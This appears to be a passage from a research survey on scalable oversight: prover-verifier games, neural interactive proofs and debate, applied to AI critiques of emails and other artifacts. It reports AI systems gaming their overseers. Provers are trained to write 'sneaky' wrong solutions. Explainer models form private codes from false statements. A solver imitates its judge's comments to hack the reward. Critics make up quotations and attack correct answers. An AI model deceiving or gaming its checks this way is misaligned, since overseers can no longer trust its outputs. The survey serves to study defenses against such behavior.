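Suppose 80% of raters are on one side (f_u = 1) and 20% on the other (f_u = −1), and that μ + i_u is 0.5 for everyone. The majority gives note A a rating of 1 and the minority gives it 0.2, while both sides give note B 0.8. Note A has the higher average, 0.84 against 0.80. But most of its appeal comes from viewpoint, so i_n is only 0.1, compared with 0.3 for note B. (The real algorithm also lowers the scores of notes with few ratings.)

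Li and colleagues propose training language models on this score. A reward model would predict how different kinds of users would rate a note, and the reward would be the expected i_n calculated from those predictions. They warn that a model could learn to write polished, neutral-sounding notes that are false, or settle on a bland style that offends nobody. A false note can score well because the score measures agreement, and people on both sides can share a mistake.

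AI bots already write half of X's Community Notes, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* (May 2026). The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counted 27 enrolled AI accounts. In another version, studied in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026), a language model drafts a note after someone flags a post, and volunteers rate the draft. People still decide which notes appear, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026).

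The best evidence on how readers receive these notes comes from *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026). It compared 1,614 notes posted by the researchers' AI system between November 2025 and January 2026 with 1,332 human-written notes on the same set of posts. The researchers prompted existing models and did not train one on the ratings, so the study shows what raters favor but not what training on their ratings would do.

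Politically neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones on a scale from 0 to 1. The advantage was nearly the same among left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, 71% of the comparisons were ties, and the AI note won 54% of the rest.

Raters could also tag a note with reasons. They credited AI notes with good sources more often than human notes (58% against 51%). Among ratings that were not fully favourable, they called AI notes incorrect about as often as human ones (24% against 23%, not a significant difference). Raters thus preferred the AI notes without judging them noticeably more accurate.

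In those less favourable ratings, raters also marked AI notes as unnecessary more often, in 37% of cases against 26%. The system had often taken a joke or an opinion literally and corrected it, even though it had a step for declining to write a note. It declined for 29% of posts because people were unlikely to find them misleading, and for another 7% because it lacked evidence. That it still criticised posts with nothing wrong with them shows how hard it is to train a model to recognise when no critique is needed.

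### Passing an automatic score with false claims

Developers will want to automate whichever reward they choose, and an explanation can get a high automatic score without being faithful. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, studied a system that explains a language model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. One model describes the activations in words, and a second tries to reconstruct them from the description. If the reconstruction is close, the description gets a high score.

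Dingeto changed one specific claim at a time to a false alternative and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. In a publicly released system, descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, yet the reconstruction detectably depended on only about 2% of their specific claims. The test misses some real dependence, so 2% is a lower bound. Most of the score came from the general topic, and a description could get the details wrong with little effect on its score.

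In a simulated setting where Dingeto knew the true content, the two models developed private codes, with the first using false statements as signals that the second had learned to interpret. When Dingeto replaced the second model with a reconstructor that had not trained with the first, the reconstruction depended far less on these false statements but still depended on the true ones. Rewarding the released system for claims that affected the reconstruction didn't help either. The score rose because the model rearranged its sentences, but the share of claims that affected the reconstruction did not detectably change.

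These explanations describe a model's internals rather than an email or a photograph, but developers could apply both tests to critiques. They could replace the domain in the ICANN critique with a wrong one and see whether the score falls. They could also score the critique with a reader model that was not used in the training, since a critic and a reader trained together may rely on signals that mean nothing to a person.

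## Training against a weak verifier and a deliberately deceptive model

One way to keep a critic and a reader model from settling on private signals is to train a model to exploit such signals, so that the reader model learns not to rely on them. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions that a much smaller model, the verifier, could judge. They also trained the prover to write wrong solutions that would fool the verifier. They aimed to make solutions more legible, meaning easier for a reader to check.

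### The training rounds

Both models came from the GPT-4 family, and the prover was built with about a thousand times as much computation as the verifier. Every problem had a known numerical answer, so a program could check whether a solution reached it. The researchers trained the prover on one half of the problems and the verifier on the other.

Each round has two phases:

1. The verifier learns to score solutions. These come from the original prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of right and wrong ones.
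2. The prover learns to raise its score with that verifier. For each problem, the prompt gives it one of two roles at random. In the helpful role, it earns most for correct solutions that the verifier rates highly. In the deceptive role, which the paper calls "sneaky", it earns most for wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly. The deceptive prompt asks for a subtle flaw that changes the answer and tells the model not to point it out.

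Both models then return to their original state, and only the collected solutions carry over. A trick that fooled the verifier in one round becomes training material for the next, so the prover has to find a new one.

The verifier gives each solution z to a problem x a score V(x, z), which can be any number. For a correct solution z⁺ and a wrong one z⁻, it learns to minimise

−log σ(V(x, z⁺) − V(x, z⁻)) + λ × the average of V(x, z)²,

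where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). (The paper prints the first term without its minus sign, but its description requires one.) If the correct solution scores 2 and the wrong one 1, the first term is 0.31. If the scores are the other way round, it is 1.31. The second term keeps scores close to zero, because otherwise the verifier could add any constant to all its scores for a problem without changing the loss.

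The prover's reward, called signed relative convincingness, depends on V′, the solution's score minus the average score of the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role. A solution fits its role if it is correct in the helpful role or wrong in the deceptive role. If V′ is zero or less, the reward is −1. If V′ is positive, the reward is V′ when the solution fits the role and −V′ when it doesn't.

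In one of the problems, Aliya is 3 years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. The table shows the reward for four solutions. The two wrong ones follow examples in OpenAI's research summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), but the scores are invented and average 0.5.

| Solution | V | V′ | Reward in helpful role | Reward in deceptive role |
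|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear: 3 × 3 = 9, 5 × 9 = 45 | 2.0 | 1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Correct but muddled, answer 45 | 0.0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong: 3 × 5 = 15, 5 × 15 = 75 | 1.2 | 0.7 | −0.7 | +0.7 |
| Wrong: 3 × 3 = 9, 5 × 9 = 36 | −1.2 | −1.7 | −1 | −1 |

(In real training each role has its own set of attempts. The table uses the same four for both so that the rewards are easy to compare.)

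In the helpful role, the muddled correct solution gets a lower reward than the wrong solution that gives 75. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately put convincingness ahead of correctness because training went better that way. They also tried a reward that put correctness first, giving V to any solution that fitted the role and −2 to any other. The helpful and deceptive solutions then developed such different styles that a tiny model could tell them apart throughout training. The researchers suspect that the verifier learned to recognise the styles instead of checking the mathematics.

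Their theory covers an idealised game in which the verifier commits to a way of scoring and the prover responds as well as it can. They prove that any stable outcome of this game is complete and sound, and that the helpful prover's solutions are all correct in such an outcome. The proof assumes that the prover can be any function from problems to solutions. Real language models don't meet that assumption, and training isn't guaranteed to reach a stable outcome, so the support for the method has to come from the experiments.

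### What people could judge in 45 seconds

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained the same prover only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but it began working through each problem in several ways, and its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible.

The researchers then asked 75 paid contractors to judge solutions from different stages of training. The contractors had 45 seconds per solution and could not use a calculator or scratch paper. They had to judge the whole solution, not just its final answer. After excluding four contractors who did no better than chance, the researchers had 15,983 judgments.

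According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors when judging solutions from the model trained only for correctness as when judging those from less heavily trained models. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not solve reliably, where readers most need to spot mistakes.

With the new method, the contractors became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those of the original model, which had learned from mathematics written by people. The helpful prover also solved many more problems than the original model, but its gain was only about half that from training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that the helpful prover reached 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness.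 Researchers call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

It is uncertain how much accuracy a model has to lose for its solutions to become easier to follow. Kirchner and colleagues could have stopped the correctness training earlier, when the model was less accurate but easier to follow, though they knew of no principled way to choose when to stop. They also had the prover find the answer and explain it in the same text, so any pressure to write clearly restricted how it could reason.

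The verifier became harder to fool. When the researchers trained new provers only to deceive it, the provers needed more and more training steps to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's computation, no attack on a verifier trained after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 steps. Other attacks might have worked, and the researchers note that there is no simple way to test them all.

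The evidence that the deceptive solutions also became harder for people to detect is much weaker, although the paper's abstract reports it as a finding. It comes from a pilot that the researchers call "potentially flawed", in which ten contractors had a minute for each solution. They saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice may have hidden a decline in their accuracy, or fatigue may have exaggerated one.

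Some of the solutions that fooled the verifier would not have fooled many people. The verifier gave a high score to one from late in training, for a problem that required counting the days from 1 November to 28 February. The solution stated that November has 11 days, subtracted 11 from 28 and got 14.

### Verifiers that are too small or too large

The method worked similarly for verifiers with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computation. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers that wrote strings of empty phrases such as "this means, this means". Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a verifier this limited can't check a solution at all. In that case, its scores would carry little information about correctness, so the prover couldn't learn anything useful from them.

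Training failed in a different way when the verifier was as large as the prover. The prover solved problems well but wrote solutions that were hard to read, and the verifier did not become more robust from round to round. The researchers' explanation is that a deceptive prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. A large verifier may also be able to follow a muddled solution, in which case training puts less pressure on the prover to write clearly.

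Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better training settings would have made either size work. Even if the pattern is real, the range applies to one family of models on one kind of problem. A developer who wanted to train explanations of phishing emails would have to search for a suitable verifier again, and could confirm the choice only by testing the explanations on people.

### Separating the solver from the translator

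Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could find the answer and another could turn its working into a clear justification. Kim and Lee built such a system. They train a solver only for correctness and then leave it unchanged. A translator receives the problem and the solver's working, and rewrites the working so that a small verifier can check it.

The translator also has two roles. In the faithful role, it has to keep the solver's answer. In the deceptive role, it receives the true answer and has to argue for a different one. The verifier scores four translations of the same working at a time, and v′ is a translation's score after rescaling the four to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward is:

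- −2 if the translation doesn't fit its role
- −2 if it fits its role but v′ ≤ 0
- v′ if it fits its role, v′ > 0, and either the role is deceptive or the solver was right
- −v′ if it fits the faithful role, v′ > 0, and the solver was wrong.

Kim and Lee tested the system on 1,024 grade-school problems.

| Model | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6 |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0 |
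| Solver's working after translation | 56.9 |
| Ordinary prover-verifier training | 22.3 |

Translation barely reduced accuracy, but the design nearly guaranteed this. The translator's prompt contains the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it, which the translator did 99.8% of the time. To show that the legibility tax is gone, Kim and Lee would also have to show that the translations are as legible as solutions from ordinary prover-verifier training, and they ran no tests with people.

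Their own example gives some reason for doubt. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question is how many it lent in total. The faithful translation from the last round calculates 3 × 42 = 126, then answers 168 without showing the step a reader would need to see, 42 + 126. The deceptive translation from the same round contains almost the same two steps but answers 126. Someone checking quickly could easily prefer it, since its answer matches its last calculation.

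The gap of almost 35 percentage points is not a good estimate of the tax for a larger model. Kim and Lee used small, old models, with Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) as the solver and translator and Qwen2 (1.5 billion) as the verifier. The 22.3% comes from their own version of Kirchner and colleagues' method, which they changed in several ways and stopped after four rounds. They add that their prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which may account for part of the loss.

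### When the solver is wrong

The solver got 43% of the test problems wrong. In these cases the faithful translator has to defend a wrong answer without being told it is wrong, since only the deceptive role receives the correct answer. Kim and Lee acknowledge in their proof that both roles are then trying to trick the verifier.

The minus sign in the last line of the reward is meant for these cases, but it only partly helps. Suppose three faithful translations of a wrong solution have v′ values of 1.5, 0.2 and −0.3. Their rewards are −1.5, −0.2 and −2. The most persuasive defence rightly gets a lower reward than the mildly persuasive one, but the unconvincing defence, which a reader would be most likely to reject, gets the lowest. This holds for any set of four translations, because v′ then can't exceed √3 (about 1.73), so −v′ is always higher than −2.

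For verdicts on artifacts, this could be worse than a small loss of accuracy. If a solver wrongly decides that a genuine login alert is fraudulent, a faithful translator will turn its reasoning into a clear and well-organised accusation. In theory a sound verifier would still reject the accusation, but the reader might believe it.

A developer could let the translator report that the solver's working doesn't support its answer. Completeness wouldn't suffer, since it requires a convincing proof only when the answer is correct. The only obstacle is the penalty for departing from the solver's answer. The translator would sometimes withhold support from a correct answer, so some of the tax would return, but readers would receive fewer polished defences of wrong answers.

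### Self-proving models, neural interactive proofs and Merlin-Arthur classifiers

Kirchner and colleagues' verifier is a neural network, so nobody can prove that it rejects every wrong solution. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a verifier that people write by hand and can analyse mathematically. For every input, and whatever the prover does, it accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s. The model learns to satisfy this verifier, either by imitating exchanges that the verifier accepted or by reinforcement learning on its own successful attempts. If it convinces the verifier on a share β of typical inputs, at least β − s of its answers are correct. Amit and colleagues trained a model to compute greatest common divisors and prove them correct. A proof that 53 is the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 only needs to show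 that 53 divides both and that 212 − 159 = 53, since any number that divides both must also divide their difference. Zhang and colleagues note that the verifier checks each answer when somebody uses the model, whereas prover-verifier games have mainly been used for training. The GRIM test could be a verifier of this kind, but nobody can write one that recognises every fraudulent email.

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) also uses a verifier that learns, but lets it question the prover over several rounds. In Kirchner and colleagues' game, the prover sends one message and the verifier scores it. In theory, a single message can settle only problems in NP, where a short certificate exists, while a longer exchange can settle problems in PSPACE. In one of Hammond and Adam-Day's experiments, the verifier has to find out whether two networks of points have the same structure.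 It can pick a point in one and ask the prover for its counterpart in the other, which a verifier that only receives messages can't do. Lay readers would do the equivalent by choosing what to ask the model about instead of reading only the evidence it selected.

Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, deal with private codes between a prover and a verifier. A program called Merlin picks part of an input to help a classifier called Arthur identify it, while another called Morgana picks a part that will mislead Arthur. Arthur doesn't know which of them made the choice and may answer "don't know". Without Morgana, Merlin could show a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island. Arthur would always be right, although boats and islands both come with sea and sky. Morgana can exploit this code by showing the sky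 behind a boat, so Arthur stops accepting sea and sky as evidence and Merlin has to show the boat. Wäldchen and colleagues also prove a bound. Let ε_c be Arthur's error rate with Merlin and ε_s the rate at which Morgana fools Arthur. If the data has no unusual correlations and Morgana searches as well as Merlin, the part Merlin shows indicates the right class with an average probability of at least about

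1 − ε_c − ε_s / (1 − ε_c + ε_s).

With both error rates at 10%, this is 80%. The researchers tested it only on small datasets, such as images of handwritten digits. *Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to small language models that answer questions from documents, by hiding parts of each document to help or mislead the model. When the text was misleading, the training lowered the rate of wrong answers by 25 to 60 percentage points. The models also learned to decline to answer when the evidence was insufficient, without seeing any examples of unanswerable questions.

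### What would replace the correct answer

Kirchner and colleagues say their method is fully general as long as the set of final answers is finite. Verdicts on artifacts meet this condition, since an email is either fraudulent or not. But a model can often guess a two-way verdict correctly, which it can rarely do with a numerical answer such as 45. The helpful role could then earn its full reward by calling the ICANN email fraudulent because it sounds urgent.

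The correct answer for an untrustworthy artifact should therefore include the flaw as well as the verdict. With planted flaws, like those in the code McAleese and colleagues used, an explanation would count as correct only if it identified the recorded flaw. This would sometimes penalise a model for finding a real flaw that nobody had recorded, so people would have to review a sample of the explanations that didn't match the record.

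### What the deceptive role would have to produce

In mathematics, the deceptive role only has to reach a wrong numerical answer, but for artifacts it has to produce both false accusations against sound ones and false reassurance about untrustworthy ones. The table gives an example of each, next to what the helpful role should produce.

| Artifact | Helpful role | Deceptive role |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent ICANN email | ICANN warns that its messages never come from icann-support.org | The address contains ICANN's name and the email passed authentication |
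| Genuine login alert from Notion | The sender's address ends in notion.so, Notion's official domain | The address mail.notion.so imitates the company's name and the message demands quick action |

The verifier needs many examples of both false accusations and false reassurance. If the deceptive role produced only accusations, nearly all the reassurance in the verifier's training data would be true, and the verifier could learn to accept any reassurance.

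Many of the deceptive arguments should also consist of true statements. The address in the ICANN email does contain ICANN's name, and the email could well have passed authentication. A verifier trained only on arguments that invent facts would learn to look for invented facts and might accept a misleading selection of real ones.

Reassurance is also a problem, because no single check can show that an artifact is trustworthy. In its helpful role, the prover has to convince the verifier that a sound email is sound, but any evidence that does so could also accompany a careful scam, such as one sent from a stolen account. The prover would find such cases in its deceptive role, and the verifier would learn to distrust reassurance in general. A developer could avoid this by having the prover defend a narrower claim, such as that the sender's domain belongs to Notion, or by letting the verifier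 answer "don't know", as Arthur can.

### Why success in school mathematics may not carry over

A school problem contains everything needed to check its solution, but to check the ICANN verdict, the verifier has to know what ICANN says about its own emails, which it can't learn from the email. The verifier would need saved web pages or a search tool that the prover could not tamper with. Otherwise it could judge only how plausible an explanation sounded, and the prover would learn to sound plausible, as happened when Wen and colleagues' reward model had to rate answers without seeing the story.

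Outside arithmetic, a small model may also be a worse stand-in for lay readers. It may have already learned that notion.so belongs to Notion, so training would not reward the prover for explaining this to readers who don't know it. It may also miss errors that readers would catch at once, as with the 11 days of November.

Labels are also harder to get. Kirchner and colleagues could check answers with a program and add 100,000 machine-written problems to their data, but for scientific claims, experts may have to settle each label and may disagree. Some verdicts are also hard to justify in words. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognising a face, which people do easily without being able to explain how. A judgement that a portrait looks artificial may be similar.

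Hammond and Adam-Day warn that training a powerful model to mislead a weaker one could produce a model that manipulates people. This matters little in school mathematics, but a model trained to convince readers that phishing emails are safe would be useful to criminals. In Kirchner and colleagues' system, the helpful and deceptive provers are a single model with different prompts, so anyone who obtained the helpful prover could try to prompt it to deceive. Training two separate models and releasing only the helpful one would be safer.

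None of these papers reports training a prover and a verifier on scams, malicious software or misinformation. Hammond and Adam-Day's experiment with computer programs comes closest. They had GPT-4o-mini insert subtle bugs into correct solutions to programming problems, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o, as the prover, then exchanged messages with GPT-4o-mini, as the verifier, which had to decide whether each program met its specification. After eight rounds of training, the verifier's accuracy under the best methods was around 11% higher than that of a verifier trained alone. Part of this gain may reflect a weak baseline, because the verifier trained alone also became much more accurate when the researchers replaced some of its guesses with the true labels during training. The experiment measured only the verifier's decisions, so it doesn't show whether the prover's messages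 would help a person find the bug.

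## Letting a second model argue back

In the training methods described so far, a verifier reads one model's argument and nobody answers it. In a debate, a second model replies, and then a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, decides which side to accept. Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, but a developer can also show a debate to someone who has to judge an artifact.

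An opponent can help a layperson mainly by pointing to the one step worth checking. Suppose a model argues that the ICANN email is genuine because the address contains ICANN's name, the email passed authentication and the owner's domain expires soon. All three statements may be true, and the owner could spend an hour confirming them without learning whether the email is genuine. If an opponent replies that ICANN warns against messages from icann-support.org, the owner only has to look up one page.

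In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe a programming task in which a program must build a tree, a branching network with one root, from n points. When you count the points in the branch that starts at each point, including the point itself, the counts must add up to a given total s. One model's program rejected a request only if s was less than n. A weaker model, acting as judge, traced the supplied examples and accepted the program.

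A critic then objected that the total can never be less than 2n − 1. With three points, the root's branch contains all three and the other two branches contain at least one each, so the total is at least five. A non-programmer could do this sum on paper. But the program would accept a request for a total of three. After reading the objection, the judge worked through this case and rejected the program.

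### The debate game

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes the original debate game, which is zero-sum. Debater A answers a yes-or-no question, splits the answer into q smaller claims and commits to all of them. Debater B picks the claim it considers wrong. A then splits that claim into q smaller ones, and they continue for d rounds until the claim is small enough for a person to judge.

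In one example, a model proposes a long change to a program and a second model reviews it. The reviewer objects that a function returns the wrong value. The first model traces the function step by step, and the reviewer challenges a step that relies on a shared library. The first model cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge now only has to look up the version number.

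If every claim splits into ten and the debate lasts four rounds, the full argument has 10,000 final steps, and the judge checks only one. If A is honest, every step holds, so B's choice doesn't matter. If A's answer is false, at least one claim at every level must be false, and B can lead the judge to a false final step if it can identify a false claim in each round.

### An argument whose flaw nobody can find

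B may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the error. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Beth Barnes described it in 2020, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that it arose naturally in experiments at the time.

In their example, x is the product of two very large primes. Both debaters, A and B, can quickly learn from the Miller-Rabin test that x is not prime, but the test doesn't find the factors, and no known method finds them efficiently. A claims that x is prime, splits the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges and asserts that none of them contains a factor. B knows that at least one assertion is false but can only guess which. Whichever range B picks, A splits it into ten again. B will almost certainly end up in a range with no factor and lose the debate.

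B loses partly because the game lets it choose only among A's claims. If B could show the judge the result of the Miller-Rabin test, it would win at once. A debate for lay readers should therefore let the opponent present its own evidence, such as a record showing that a torch app sends out the user's contacts, even if the opponent can't identify which of the app's functions is responsible. This doesn't remove the problem, because sometimes a layperson couldn't check the opponent's reason for doubt.

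### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues solve this by no longer requiring the opponent to locate the flaw. One model, the prover, splits its answer into claims as before. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each claim is true. The prover then has to pick a claim whose estimate is wrong and label the estimate too high or too low. Its reward grows with the size of the error, but it is penalized if it gets the direction wrong.

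Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither model can tell which. The estimator can give each claim a 10% chance of being false. The prover picks one, which is probably true, so the estimator is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover does the same in the next round, the estimator is off by about one point. The prover therefore earns very little from hiding the flaw. It also starts with a smaller reward, because that reward depends on the probability the estimator assigns to its main answer.

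This makes an honest prover's job harder, because an estimator can undermine a sound argument by assigning slightly too low a probability to many of its claims. The protocol therefore works only for arguments that tolerate small doubts about their claims. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong.

For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works. To change the majority, someone would have to overturn a sixth of all studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. If each favourable study has a 25% chance of being overturned, the majority could change every time, so ρ = 4. An argument that a program is safe because each of its 50 functions is harmless is much more fragile. If each function has a 1% chance of being harmful, the program could have a 50% chance of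 being unsafe, so ρ = 50.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees.

- Completeness: if an honest prover can answer every claim correctly and its argument is ρ-stable, its expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does. (A small share of questions may be exceptions.)
- Soundness: for every prover there is an estimator that limits the prover's average payoff to at most P/ρ^(d+1) + η, where P is the share of questions the prover answers correctly and η is a small margin.

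A prover that is right 60% of the time can therefore earn little more than 60% of what an honest prover is guaranteed. But the guaranteed payoff can be tiny. With three rounds, it is 1/256 for the drug argument and about one in six million for an argument with ρ = 50 at every step. In practice, the protocol would work much better for accusations that depend on one flaw than for reassurances that depend on every part being sound.

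The estimator also needs more computation than the prover, by a factor that can grow as 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims each claim splits into. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion for ten. The guarantees hold on average over many questions, so an individual debate can still end with the wrong verdict. They also assume that the human judgement in the last round is correct. A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the theorem's original definition of stability.

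Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, study debate with a judge who makes mistakes. In their model, the debaters never see the right answers and learn only from the judge's verdicts. For any number m above 1, they construct a problem on which the best learner makes m mistakes with a perfect judge, but at least on the order of m × k mistakes if k verdicts are wrong. In ordinary learning from labels, by contrast, the error rate can settle at the share of wrong labels. They also construct problems that two cooperating debaters can learn but two opposed ones cannot. These are worst cases built for a proof, so real models may do better.

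Prover-estimator debate has also had an early practical test. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used it to train language models on questions about long texts. They report misaligned incentives, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

### Training a solver and a critic before a weaker judge

A model trained against a judge, with no opponent to argue back, can quickly come to fool that judge. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained models on grade-school mathematics using their own judgements of their answers as the reward. The judge passed 72% of answers before training and 94% after, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%.

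*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a critic prevents this. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model supplies the reward. The experiment used competition mathematics, where a program could compare each final answer with the right one. One model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family played both the solver and the critic. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the solver's final answer was correct and did not change during training.

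The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six favoured the solver, it earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25. The researchers compared this setup with training the solver without a critic, using the same judge, and with training it on the true answers.

| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6 |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7 |
| True answers | 77.3 |

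The critic reached 74.7%, closing about 45% of the gap between the other two methods, which reached 72.6% and 77.3%. This is a gain of only two percentage points, and the statistics overstate its certainty because they treat several attempts at the same problem as independent.

After accuracy peaked, the verdicts of a judge without a critic matched the truth less and less, and the solver's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the solver kept most of its accuracy. This difference matters more than the peak itself. A developer who has no true answers can't see when accuracy peaks, so a method that stays accurate afterwards is much safer to use.

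The solver that trained alone learned to insert comments into its solutions that were written to look like the judge's own. By 30% of the way through training, it did this in about 90% of solutions. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver that faced a critic did not learn to do this, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

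The critic's behaviour was less encouraging. It learned to point out steps that the solver had skipped, which is desirable, but also to quibble over the wording of problems. Its instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely did, because it received a higher reward when the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one.

### Word limits on the critic

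In preliminary runs without a word limit, the judge tended to favour length. The critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues therefore penalised critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. All three limits kept the game balanced, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used bold text and sometimes dominated. Kenton and colleagues think critics will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. But a short limit can stop a critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

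The researchers also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Against this judge, the critic often bluffed by making up quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable and the solver more accurate, whereas a reply had not helped with the ordinary judge. A lay reader who can't follow the mathematics is probably closer to the weakened judge, so a reply may be worth the extra text.

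In another test, they rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whether the solution was right or wrong. The critic improved slowly, even though separate training showed that it could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Knowing the right verdict evidently did not make it easy to convince the judge.

### Why another team's critic exploited the judge

In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), the solver also became more accurate, but the judge became less reliable and increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language. When it had two turns, it sometimes called the solution correct in the first and attacked it in the second, when the solver could no longer reply.

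Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the difficulty of the task. Wells and colleagues' starting model could already solve most of their problems, and the judge could already assess most of the solutions, so neither debater had much to learn honestly. Kenton and colleagues think this led the other team to handicap the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Kenton's team used harder problems and more capable models, and adjusted all of the model's internal numbers in training.

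The experiments differed in all these ways at once, so nobody can say which difference mattered. The results are also more similar than they first appear, since Kenton and colleagues' critic exploited the judge too when the critic had no word limit or the judge was weak. In both experiments the critic got no reward for admitting that a solution was correct, and the solver improved anyway. A dishonest critic may be tolerable if a developer wants only a better solver, but much less so if a layperson will read what it writes.

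### Hidden texts and verified quotations

Earlier experiments created a gap in knowledge by hiding a text from the judge. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the usual design. The judge has to answer a question about a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the debaters have read but the judge has not. The debaters can show the judge certified quotations from the story. In the comparison setup, called consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer, which is right half the time.

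Short debates of this kind did not help people. Later work found that debate beat consultancy, first with people as debaters and then with language models. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to report that training models to debate made a judge more accurate. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that the advantage shrank when the judge could see the text, so some of the benefit may have come from the debaters finding the relevant passage for the judge.

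A lay reader who won't read a whole study still benefits when a model finds the relevant passage. A second model can also supply the context that a genuine quotation leaves out. If one model quotes the 2005 chloroquine study, the other can quote the same study's sentence about Vero E6 cells, and the reader can find both passages there.

### People who started with the wrong belief

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. The experiments covered ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the participants began with a false general belief about their topic. Each participant chose between two specific statements, read a debate between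 two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

In the experiment that tested this basic form of debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). In the consultancy experiment, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is not a significant change.

The percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. The group improved, but 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing between two statements. The consultancy group also started with a higher score, and with groups this small, the nine-point gap between the final scores could be due to chance. The results are therefore better evidence that debate can correct a false belief than that people who read a debate will judge reliably.

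Combining people's judgements helped. When Carro and colleagues took a vote among people who had read the debate, weighted by each person's confidence, the groups were right 65.3% of the time, up from 45.8% before the debate. In the experiment where people discussed the debate in small groups, the discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after.

Weaker models gained little as judges, and some got worse. Without induced beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. That drop is another reason not to rely on a small model as a stand-in for lay readers.

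### COVID-19 claims and prior beliefs

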